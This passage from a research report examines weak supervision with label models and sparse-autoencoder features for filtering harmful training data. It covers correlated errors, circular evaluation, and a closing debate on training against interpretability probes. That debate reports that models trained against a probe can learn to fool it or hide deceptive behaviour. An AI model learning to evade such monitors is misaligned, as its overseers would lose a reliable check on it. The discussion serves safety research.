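Comparing this with the covariances cancels the $J$ terms and leaves an equation for $p$. The other method tries a range of values for $p$ and keeps the one that makes the votes most probable. The second method did at least as well in tests on simulated and real data.

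*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) shows that, with more than three functions, each function can be assigned one number so that the covariance of any two functions is the product of their numbers. Sorting the functions by these numbers ranks them by the average of their sensitivity and specificity. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) applies this approach to classifiers used to search for signs of new physics in particle-collider data.

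### How prevalence changes the final label

Low prevalence also affects how the developer should combine the votes. Each of the two strong features fires on 80% of harmful documents and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag from either multiplies the odds of harm by 80. If both fire, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%. If only one fires, the probability is 1.6%.

Jaffe and colleagues' voting rule ignores prevalence and picks the label that makes the votes most likely. In this example, it would label a document harmful after a single flag. Per million documents, it would catch 960 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also remove nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Including prevalence and removing only documents that are more likely harmful than not would catch 640 and remove about 100 harmless ones. A developer who cares more about missing harmful documents than losing harmless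 ones could choose a threshold between the two, but would need roughly accurate probabilities to do so.

### Do label models beat a majority vote?

Ratner, Bach and colleagues originally tested Snorkel, a software system for data programming, on six tasks, such as finding drug side effects in research abstracts and abnormalities in chest X-rays. Classifiers trained on its labels scored 132% higher on average than earlier rule-based approaches and came within 3.6% of classifiers trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

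Most of this gain came from combining many rules and training a classifier on the result. Weighting the rules by estimated accuracy improved the final classifiers by 5.8% on average over giving every rule the same weight. It improved the labels themselves by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a majority vote. The smallest gain was in a chemistry task where only 4.1% of examples were positive, the lowest share Ratner and colleagues report for any task. That is still about 40 times the share in the forum example.

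They explain the variation by the average number of votes per example, $d$. When few functions vote, they rarely disagree, so weights have little to change. When very many vote, a simple majority is usually right anyway. With few votes, the expected gain in accuracy is at most

$$d^2\,\bar{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{\alpha})$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the functions' average accuracy. With 0.1 votes per document and 75% accuracy, the limit is about 0.2 percentage points. This sounds negligible, but harmful documents make up only 0.1% of the forum data, so a small change in overall accuracy could include many of them.

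Independent comparisons have been less favourable. Wu and colleagues scored the labels from several label models on 14 standard datasets, using F1 or accuracy depending on the task. The table includes three of the individual tasks and MeTaL, which later became Snorkel's default label model.

| Method | Average of 14 | Income from census data | Spam text messages | Chemicals causing disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
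| Majority vote | 65.0 | 22.2 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 44.5 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 0.1 |
| Data programming | 60.6 | 11.1 | 83.8 | 33.9 |
| MeTaL | 65.5 | 51.1 | 57.7 | 67.9 |
| FlyingSquid | 59.6 | 17.1 | 74.4 | 69.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | 69.0 | 56.1 | 84.1 | 71.0 |

MeTaL beat the majority vote by only half a point on average, but it was 29 points better on the census data and 26 points worse on spam. A developer without labels could not directly tell which case applied. The best method was Wu and colleagues' own, a neural network trained on artificial vote tables. It approximates the average of all possible sets of true labels for which most of the functions beat chance in each class. When they required every function to beat chance in each class, the average score fell to 67.6, because many real functions don't meet that requirement.

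Fu and colleagues had reported much larger gains for FlyingSquid. On the task of finding married couples in news articles, where 7% of examples were positive, a classifier trained on FlyingSquid's labels had an F1 score of 49.6, compared with 19.3 for one trained on majority votes. Wu and colleagues scored the labels directly on what appears to be the same task, and got 49.9 for FlyingSquid and 51.6 for the majority vote. Because the majority vote's score more than doubled while FlyingSquid's hardly changed, the way researchers handle ties, texts without votes and the final classifier may matter more than the choice of label model.

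*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and more realistic benchmark. It uses tasks with many classes, uneven classes or specialist subjects, and its labelling functions are more carefully written. It trains classifiers on the combined votes, then trains them further on correctly labelled examples. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best overall. On unfair clauses in terms of service, where over 90% of examples belong to one class, the F1 scores with 200 correct labels were 0.582 for majority vote, 0.572 for Dawid–Skene, 0.557 for Snorkel and 0.352 for FlyingSquid. Training on the 200 correct labels alone gave 0.347.

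The labelling functions were therefore very useful on this task, but estimating their accuracies gave no improvement over a simple vote. The extra training on correct labels may have hidden some differences between the label models. On a task about chemicals and proteins, for example, all four methods scored between 0.606 and 0.625 with 100 correct labels, and between 0.813 and 0.820 with 1,607.

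A simple majority vote would work badly if every feature that doesn't fire counts as a vote against the label. Suppose a developer picks twenty features for different kinds of harm. If only three of them fire on a dangerous document, the majority would label it safe by 17 votes to 3. The realistic alternatives are fixed rules, such as requiring two features to fire, or learned weights. None of these benchmarks compares the two for features that fire on a tiny share of texts.

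### Using SAE features as labelling functions

No published pipeline appears to have fitted a label model to SAE features, although nothing technical prevents it. Labelling functions can be any rules that vote on a label, and *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) includes existing models among the common kinds. In one of its examples, Google used a topic model to identify content unrelated to the products it wanted to classify.

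A developer would run the annotator model and its SAE over a large unlabelled sample, give each chosen feature a threshold, and record whether it fired anywhere in each document. Related features would have to share a single vote, since features split from one concept are unlikely to make independent errors. The developer would then estimate each vote's sensitivity and specificity, calculate a probability of harm for every document in the sample, and train a classifier that needs less compute on those probabilities to label the full corpus. Rathi and Radford did this last step with their medical labels, but they set the voting rule by hand.

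Thresholding activations discards information, because strong activations are usually more reliable than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes a label model called CAGE that accepts continuous scores, so it could in principle use activation strengths directly. It also takes the user's estimates of each function's quality, which makes the fit more stable.

Some published work uses single features as detectors but chooses them with true labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) matched features to the labels in an annotated dataset by how well each feature predicted them, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each label is. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) used 600 labelled texts to pick one feature for each class and tested those features on another 1,200. Single directions from a simpler decomposition of the same activations, which required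 no SAE training, were better detectors in all 18 comparisons, by between almost nothing and 0.18 in AUC.

Other papers fit label models to different kinds of evidence. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) generates labelling functions automatically from a text's wording, structure and meaning, then combines them with Snorkel. *SALUS* (2026) looks for errors in benchmarks that test whether AI systems can turn questions into database queries. It converts evidence from several AI agents into votes and fits a label model to them. On 298 manually checked tasks, functions from different categories of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.081. *SALUS* cites this as support for its design, but the low correlation could also mean that many of the functions are weak, since accurate functions respond to the same true label and should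 therefore be correlated.

The closest precedent for choosing the features is *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020). It generated a large pool of labelling functions, such as a rule that assigns posts containing "launch" to a forum about space. People judged whether rules from this pool would do better than chance, and a model learned from their answers which other rules to include. In the text experiments, people had to label at least 600 individual texts to match the performance achieved with 200 judgements about rules, and judging a rule also took less time than labelling a text.

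A person can see exactly what a keyword rule does, though. Judging a feature would probably take longer, because its description is often wrong.

Boecking and colleagues also derived a way to rank functions when the developer can keep only some of them:

$$(2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1) \times \text{coverage}$$

Coverage is the share of texts on which the function votes. A feature that is right 95% of the time but fires on one text in a thousand scores 0.0009, while one that is right 60% of the time and fires on a tenth of texts scores 0.02. The ranking suits tasks with common classes, but it would discard nearly every feature that detects a rare danger. Measuring coverage only on texts likely to be harmful would avoid this, but the developer would first need a way to find those texts.

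A developer with a few true labels can use a simpler method. *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* fits the weights of its labelling functions directly to a small labelled dataset instead of inferring them from agreement among the functions. Fitting a few weights usually takes far fewer labels than training a full classifier. But a probe may need only about ten positive examples, so label models are most useful for harms where a developer has almost no examples.

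## When does an estimate made without true labels go wrong?

An accuracy estimate based on agreement goes wrong when the labelling functions make the same mistakes, or when they agree on a concept other than the one the developer wants to label. Shared mistakes raise agreement just as accuracy does, so the developer usually can't detect the problem from the votes alone. Features from a single model are especially likely to share mistakes.

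The estimates described so far assume that errors are independent among texts with the same true label, which statisticians call conditional independence.

### Why features from one model err together

An SAE computes all its features from the same activations, so if the annotator model misrepresents a text, many features can be wrong at once. Suppose a programming tutorial explains how to "kill a child process", which means stopping a program that another program started. Features for violence, threats and harm to children may all fire if the annotator represents this phrase partly as violence. The label model would then count three votes that all come from one mistake.

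The SAE also adds overlap, because it may split one concept into several features that fire on similar text, and because all its features reflect the same training data. How the developer selects features can add more. One language model usually writes all the feature descriptions, so if it describes several pesticide features as being about poison, a developer looking for poison will select all of them, and they will all fire on the same gardening advice.

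Feature absorption causes the opposite problem, because it stops useful features from firing together. In the earlier example of documents about poisoning people, the cyanide feature had absorbed the general poison feature's cases, so the two never fired together. The cyanide feature fired on 25% of the target documents and 0.3% of the others, a difference of 0.25. Applying the formula for rare labels to the poison, cyanide and arsenic features, with the correct prevalence, gives an estimate of −0.03 for that difference, so a label model would treat the useful cyanide feature as worthless.

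### Two overlapping features and a third source

Suppose features A and B come from one SAE and each labels 70% of texts correctly. They respond to nearly the same things, so they agree on 95% of texts. Source C is a text classifier that labels 80% of texts correctly, and its errors are independent of theirs. Half of the texts are harmful, and each source errs equally often on harmful and harmless texts.

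If A and B made independent errors, they would agree on only 58% of texts. They actually agree on 95%: they are both right on 67.5% and both wrong on 27.5%. Each agrees with C on 62%.

The three-source formula from the previous section starts by doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1, which gives 0.90 for A and B and 0.24 for the other two pairs. Then

$$a_A^2 = \frac{0.90 \times 0.24}{0.24} = 0.90, \qquad a_C^2 = \frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{0.90} = 0.064$$

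The square roots are 0.949 and 0.253, so the formula puts A and B at 97% accuracy and C, the best source, at only 63%.

The errors carry over into the labels. When A and B vote "harmful" and C votes "harmless", the label model gives a 99.9% probability of harm, but the true figure is 38%. The final labels would be right on 71.5% of texts, although the label model would estimate 98%. C's votes alone would be right on 80%. A simple majority vote would produce the same labels as the label model without the overconfident probabilities.

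Ratner and colleagues give a more extreme case with ten labeling functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time. The other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates 100% accuracy for the identical functions and 50% for the good ones. The identical functions get the higher estimate because they never disagree with each other, as would be the case if they were perfectly accurate, while the good functions occasionally do.

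### Why agreement can't separate accuracy from shared error

The independent explanation is only one of many that fit the votes of A, B and C. Every row of this table produces each combination of votes equally often:

| Accuracy of A and B | Accuracy of C | Texts on which A and B are both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 100% | 35.5% |
| 65% | 90% | 32.5% |
| 70% | 80% | 27.5% |
| 80% | 70% | 17.5% |
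| 97% | 63% | 0.1% |

Only the last row has independent errors, so a label model that assumes independence will always return that row. More unlabelled text can't help, because all the rows would produce the same votes.

A fourth source can reveal that some sources share errors, because different trios then give conflicting estimates, but it doesn't identify which ones. Suppose D is right on 75% of texts and makes independent errors. Calculating A's accuracy from A, C and D gives the correct 70%, but any trio that includes both A and B gives 97%. Exactly the same votes would occur if A and B were 97% accurate and independent, while C and D were 63% and 61% accurate and shared errors. The votes can't rule out that explanation, but a developer who knows that A and B come from one SAE has good reason to reject it.

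*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a similar result for two models that judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept one claim and reject the other, they could both be right or both be wrong, and their votes would be the same in either case.

Some errors that two models share can be identified with certainty without labels. If both models accept two contradictory claims, both are wrong about whichever one is false. Gorbett and colleagues used this to calculate a minimum rate of shared error for 15 open-weight models. When they read the models' activations with probes, such contradictions accounted for only 5% to 39% of the shared errors on three of the four datasets tested. Most of the rest were consistent mistakes, which checking for contradictions cannot find.

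A developer could adapt this test to a text filter by editing harmful texts to make them harmless. If an edit removed the harm, the features that fire on both versions share a false alarm on the edited text.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test when no existing test is reliable enough to give the true diagnosis. They use latent class models, which work like label models. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can estimate the accuracy of two tests by applying both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests must make independent errors. Adding more tests or populations doesn't generally remove the need for an assumption about how the errors are related.

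Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, applied a model of this kind to three hearing tests given to 666 people. They checked the model's estimates against the people's true diagnoses, which the model had not used.

| Measure | Estimated without diagnoses | True |
|---|---|---|
| People with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Impaired people who test positive, by test | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
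| Unimpaired people who test positive, by test | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |
| Chance of impairment after three positive tests | 99% | 63% |
| Chance of impairment after three negative tests | 1% | 23% |

The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three tests because the tests tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers could not have detected this from the model's fit. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns, so it can match the frequencies exactly even when its assumption that the tests' errors are independent is false.

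With more tests, researchers can fit models that allow for shared errors, but they have to assume how those errors are related. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that a wrong assumption can bias the accuracy estimates. With few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which is right.

Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, describe two common models while studying tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. One gives each person a hidden score, such as the severity of the infection, that affects every test. The other assumes that every test classifies some clear-cut cases correctly but may misclassify everyone else. According to earlier work they review, researchers usually can't tell the two models apart with ten or fewer tests. They also found that the models fitted poorly when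 prevalence was low, as it usually is for harmful text.

In text filtering, the close parallel to severity is how blatant the harm is. Suppose the million forum documents include 500 blatantly harmful ones and 500 subtly harmful ones. Each of three features fires on 90% of the blatant documents, 10% of the subtle ones and no harmless ones, so its true recall is 50%. Even if the features are independent within each group, a model that assumes they are independent across all harmful documents would estimate each feature's recall at 89% and the number of harmful documents at about 520. In effect, it would count the blatant group as harmful and treat flags on the subtle group as false alarms.

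This error could occur even with features from different models, because a subtle document may be hard for all of them. In medicine, knowing the true diagnosis for some patients can greatly reduce the problem. According to an NIH summary of later work by Albert and Dodd, having it for even a small percentage of patients makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

### Agreement on the wrong concept

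A label model can also give accurate estimates for the wrong concept. Fitting it finds a hidden yes-or-no property that explains why the functions agree, but the votes alone can't establish that this property is harm.

Suppose a developer wants to find instructions for growing dangerous pathogens and picks three features, but all three respond to medical vocabulary instead. Of a million documents, 100,000 use medical vocabulary and 1,000 contain dangerous instructions. Medical vocabulary appears in 700 of the dangerous documents, and the other 300 use everyday language. If the features recognise medical vocabulary well and make independent errors, the label model will identify the 100,000 medical documents almost perfectly. It will also correctly estimate how accurately the features detect medical vocabulary, but not how accurately they detect dangerous instructions. As a filter for dangerous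 instructions, the labels would have a recall of 70% and a precision of 0.7%.

Adding a better source might not correct this. A perfect detector of dangerous instructions would fire on only 700 of the 100,000 documents that the label model treats as positive, so its estimated recall would be 0.7%. The other 300 documents it flagged would look like false alarms. Checking the three original features for independence wouldn't help either, because their errors as detectors of medical vocabulary are independent.

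Medicine has the same problem. Koukounari and colleagues note that symptoms such as genital ulcers and painful urination, which researchers use as signs of schistosomiasis, can also result from chlamydia. A model fitted to those symptoms might partly detect chlamydia instead. Pepe and Janes cite a more basic objection, that a test's accuracy has no clear meaning if nobody has defined the disease. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that researchers need a clear clinical definition of the disease and must know how the tests produce their results.

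Estimates based on a model's activations can also track the wrong concept. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained without labels were meant to detect whether a statement was true, but detected other prominent properties of the text instead. SAE training also favours common concepts, so a dictionary may have many features for medical vocabulary and none for dangerous instructions. In that case, choosing more features from the dictionary would only increase agreement on the wrong concept.

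### Learning which functions overlap

A label model can correct for shared errors if the developer specifies which functions overlap. Ratner and colleagues found this impractical to do by hand, partly because users kept changing their functions. Including every possible pair takes about 45 minutes for 100 functions and 10,000 texts, while their automatic method selects pairs from the votes in 15 seconds. A threshold determines how many pairs the method includes. On a task about drug side effects, including more pairs improved the labels until the model began to overfit.

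Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, separate two causes of correlation. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the votes. Its inverse can be written as

$$\Sigma^{-1} = K - \mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^\top$$

The second term, built from a single vector $\mathbf{z}$, comes from the true label, which affects every function. Off its diagonal, the matrix $K$ is nonzero only where two functions depend on each other directly. If few pairs do, $K$ is mostly zeros, and an algorithm can separate the two terms. Separating them improved F1 by up to 4.64 points over assuming the functions were independent, on tasks involving images and relationships in text.

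Their guarantee that only one such separation exists requires many functions. If each function overlaps with at most $d$ others, the number needed is at least

$$41\,d^2$$

and more if the functions vary in accuracy or correlation. With one overlap per function, that means at least 41 functions, and with five, about 1,000. The method may work with fewer, but the requirement shows how much it depends on overlaps being rare. Features that all read the same activations may have a common source of error that affects every one of them. Such an error would look much like the effect of the true label, so the method is better suited to finding near-duplicate features than to finding a blind spot of the whole annotator.

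Including dependencies between rules can also make the results worse. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski, 2021), researchers tested keyword rules on film reviews and on biographies of professors and teachers. They used the true labels to find the strongest dependencies, such as "not worth" correcting a vote from "worth". On the reviews, including the strongest few improved the final classifier by less than half a point of AUC. Including more than a handful lowered AUC by up to 4 points on one task and 8 on the other. Learning the dependencies automatically also gave worse results than ignoring them.

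The paper derives a limit on how far the two kinds of label model can differ in the probability they give to a label:

$$|p_{\text{dep}} - p_{\text{ind}}| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_1 - \theta \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mu_2 \rVert_1$$

Here $\theta$ contains the accuracy weights in the model without dependencies, $\mu_1$ contains the accuracy weights in the model with them, $\mu_2$ contains the strengths of the dependencies, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute values. The limit is the same whichever model is correct, so it gives no reason to think that adding false dependencies is safer than omitting real ones.

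Rühling Cachay and colleagues suggest starting with the independent model, since their keyword rules were probably close to independent. SAE features are likely to overlap much more, so that advice may not suit them. They also recommend comparing label models on a small labelled set, because a developer can't otherwise tell whether modelling the dependencies has helped. Grouping obviously related features into one vote avoids some of the risk of modelling dependencies, since it doesn't require estimating the strength of each overlap.

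### Letting accuracy vary with the text

Functions may also err together because they all work badly on a certain kind of text, such as Hindi. *Leveraging Instance Features for Label Aggregation in Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Song and Ratner, 2022) addresses this with FABLE, a label model that uses information about each example as well as the functions' votes. It learns several patterns of accuracy and predicts how much each applies to a given example. On 11 standard datasets, FABLE scored higher on average than nine other methods. On artificial data, its advantage over a similar model without this information tended to be larger when the functions' accuracy depended more on the example.

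A model like this could learn that blatant and subtle documents produce different patterns of votes. It would still need evidence that the subtle ones are harmful, and the votes provide very little if the features rarely fire on them.

### Intervals that don't assume independence

Another approach is to calculate a range instead of a single estimate. The method in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) starts with limits on each function's error rate. It then considers every set of label probabilities that fits both the votes and those limits. For a group of texts $I$, the interval for the share that is harmful is

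$$\left[\;\min_{p \in U} \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} p_i\,,\;\; \max_{p \in U} \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} p_i\;\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that text $i$ is harmful and $U$ contains all the sets of probabilities that fit. The functions can share errors in any way.

The same reasoning works well on sources A, B and C if the developer knows their true error rates of 30%, 30% and 20%. Those rates imply that when C contradicts both features, the features are right between 32% and 39% of the time. The true figure is 38%, but the label model's estimate was 99.9%.

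However, if the developer takes the error rates from the three-source formula, the interval becomes 99.8% to 100%, which is narrow but completely wrong. Álvarez and colleagues prove that their intervals are at least as likely to contain the true value as the limits on the error rates are to be correct. A developer therefore doesn't need to know how the errors overlap, but needs reliable limits on the error rates from another source, such as a small labelled sample.

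### Does a second language model add an independent vote?

Adding a second annotator model may not solve the problem, even if it has different activations and a different SAE, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models may therefore make less independent errors than the models they replace.

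Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

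On the main dataset, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were as informative as 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli let them use the correct answers. People disagree about many of the test items, so some shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings.

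Tests with clearer answers give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Unexpected events tend to make forecasters err together, whether they are models or people, so such events probably don't fully explain the difference.

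These studies compared models' answers, whereas features come from activations. Gorbett and colleagues compared written answers with probes of activations on true-or-false claims. After adjusting for how often each answered "true", both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between probe errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell by only about one percentage point with one type of probe and not at all with another.

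Gorbett and colleagues' formula shows what such a correlation would mean for a text filter. If two annotators miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of harmful texts, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

In an earlier example, two filters that each missed 20% of harmful texts caught 96% together when their misses were unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of 0.28, they would catch about 92%, which is still much better than one filter alone. Correlated errors distort accuracy estimates more. If three annotators are each right on 80% of texts and their errors have the same correlation, the three-source formula would estimate 87% accuracy for each, understating their error rate by about a third.

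## Is it circular for a model to label its successor's data?

It is partly circular, and the harm depends on what the developer reuses. A score is weak evidence if it is computed from the same features that selected the data. If old labels guide the choice of new features, a blind spot can last for generations of models. Labelling data with a frozen earlier model does not directly reward the successor for hiding anything from its developers, though training a model against its own features might. The earlier model could also have aims that nobody intended.

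### When the same features select the data and score the result

If a developer removes every document on which any of the chosen features fires, running the same features over the remaining documents will flag nothing, whether the filter caught 80% of the harmful documents or 8%.

Several published evaluations are partly circular. Rathi and Radford trimmed their medical test articles with the same method that labelled their training data, and *Qwen-Scope* measured feature coverage on examples that had been kept because they activated the target features. Both papers also included tests that didn't depend on features, such as medical exams and harmful requests.

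Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, made the loop especially tight. They had a language model pick out the features relevant to a task, then looked for those that fired in a large reference dataset but not in their own training data. For each missing feature, they generated a few texts from its description and chose one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly. They showed this pair to a language model as a guide for writing more, and kept only new texts that activated the feature above a threshold. Their measure of success was

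$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{relevant features active in the generated data}}{\text{relevant features active in the reference data}}$$

Coverage had to rise, because the same features found the gaps, chose the texts and supplied the score.

Public benchmarks tested the data without relying on the model's internal features. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests how well models follow instructions, 2,000 of the new examples gave a win rate comparable to that of an earlier method with 300,000. Li and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between coverage and benchmark performance. These results are better evidence than coverage alone, although carefully made data might do well on both coverage and benchmarks for other reasons.

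Circularity can also come from the test questions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (September 2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues estimated how much each example of bad advice contributed to emergent misalignment. They calculated these influence scores from a model's answers to 44 questions, then tested retrained models on the same questions. Scores calculated from half of the questions gave the same results on the full set, but the full set included that half. The stronger evidence against circularity is that scores based on one type of question, such as everyday advice, worked reasonably well on other types.

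### A missed category over two generations

In the forum example, the features missed 200 of the 1,000 harmful documents. Of those, 150 were about making a nerve agent and the other 50 were spread across many subjects.

The developer now trains a classifier that takes little compute to run on the feature labels and uses it to filter the corpus. Many of the 50 scattered documents resemble ones the features flagged, so the classifier might catch 40 of them. The 150 nerve-agent documents are all labeled "harmless", and the classifier passes them all. Recall has risen from 80% to 84%, but nerve-agent instructions now make up 94% of the harmful documents left in the successor's training data, compared with 15% at the start.

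In the next round, the successor becomes the annotator. Suppose it has learned enough to have a feature that fires on all 300 documents about the nerve agent, including the 150 that don't explain how to make it. To find useful features, the developer uses the old labels to compare how often each feature fires on harmful and harmless documents. All 300 documents are labelled harmless, so the feature scores slightly below zero and the developer rejects it. The old labels therefore preserve a gap that the new annotator could have closed.

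Researchers who study self-training, in which a classifier learns from an earlier version's labels, call this kind of problem confirmation bias. Discarding the classifier's uncertainty makes it worse. If the first classifier gives a document a 30% chance of being harmful and the developer records it as harmless, the next classifier learns that the right answer was 0%. The developer could preserve the uncertainty by keeping the probability or leaving the document unlabelled.

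The successor may also label text less accurately on the subjects that the first filter removed successfully, because it was trained on so little text about them. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, and the smaller ones were also noticeably worse at recognising medical text. A large filtered successor might therefore recognise text about poisons in general but have trouble separating dangerous instructions from ordinary toxicology. No published study appears to have followed feature labels through two real generations of models, so the size of either effect is unknown.

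### When errors shrink instead

A classifier can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose that texts of a certain kind have a probability $\eta$ of being harmful, and each label is wrong at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of these texts labelled harmful is then

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\eta$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, this share exceeds one half exactly when $\eta$ does. For example, if 90% of the texts are harmful and 30% of the labels are wrong, 66% of the texts will be labelled harmful. With enough examples, a classifier can learn from these labels that the kind as a whole is harmful.

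The nerve-agent labels violate the assumption that errors are random, because they are wrong every time on one recognisable kind of text. A better classifier will therefore learn the mistake more thoroughly.

Rathi and Radford describe training their classifier as a form of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a model becomes more accurate than the weaker source of labels it learns from. This improvement isn't automatic, since their larger probe improved on a smaller probe's labels for tokens but not for documents.

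### Does training on a signal ruin it as a check?

Developers also want to read a model's internals to check whether it is deceptive or has unwanted goals. Using the same kind of signal in training might make it useless for that purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique".

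Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues for using interpretability in training. One training example can teach many things at once, and Goodfire wants developers to choose among them. Its illustration is a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at maths and also teaches it to talk like a pirate. To see what a text would teach, Goodfire calculates a number for each SAE feature:

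$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)\;\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_t$$

Here $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ is the feature's strength on token $t$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction, $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation, and $T$ is the number of tokens. A large positive or negative value means that the training step is strongly related to that feature. A developer could then try to keep the changes related to maths and block those related to pirates.

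Goodfire concedes that the obvious ways of doing this fail. If a developer removes the pirate directions from the gradient, the model learns another way to represent talking like a pirate. Training a model to lower a probe's score can also teach it to fool the probe. Goodfire therefore tries not to work against what the model would learn from the data, and it cites its experiments on hallucinations, where a model makes up facts. In those experiments, a probe supplied the reward for reinforcement learning by reading a frozen copy of the model instead of the one being trained. According to Goodfire, the method still worked after billions of tokens of training, and the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

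To keep an independent check on the model, Goodfire suggests using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. SAEs take little compute to run once trained, so they suit training. Developers test a model far less often, so they can use slower tools for testing, such as AI agents that investigate the model's internals. Goodfire acknowledges that this solution is hypothetical. The most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one might defeat others.

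Critics doubt that a check on a model's internals would still work once a developer trains against them. One critic, in the discussion under *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), argues that if the bad behaviour then seems to disappear, it may only have become harder to see. The critic also expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has already shown that it hides problems, whereas the companies should first have to show that it doesn't.

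The post's author, who has worked on such methods, replies that interpretability includes many tools and that one may keep working after another breaks. The author adds that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to depend on, so it's unclear how much there is to lose. The author considers it riskiest to retrain the probe at least every few hundred steps while training against it, because the model may end up with no representation that a probe can read. After training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably still train a new one that works.

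Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward method is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. But he thinks the human brain does something similar without the same failure. People feel compassion when they merely believe a distant friend is suffering, so part of the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs.

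In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants but doesn't directly change the beliefs that the reward system reads, so nothing pushes those beliefs into a form the system can't recognise. Language models have no such separation. Byrnes later added that even a system with this separation could go wrong if it happened to try a deceptive plan that its detector missed, because the reward would make it repeat the plan. He considers the idea worth studying and doesn't know whether it would work.

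Goodfire's hallucination experiments are the most direct evidence in this dispute, but they concern one behaviour and come from a company that sells interpretability tools. A probe that still detects hallucinations after training doesn't show that a probe for deception would still work after similar training.

### Why choosing data is different

Most of this dispute is about scoring the model that is being trained. A developer who filters data with an earlier, frozen model scores only text, and does so before the successor's training begins. If $w(z)$ is the weight given to example $z$, with 0 for a removed example, each training step follows the gradient

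$$\sum_z w(z)\,\nabla_\theta L_\theta(z)$$

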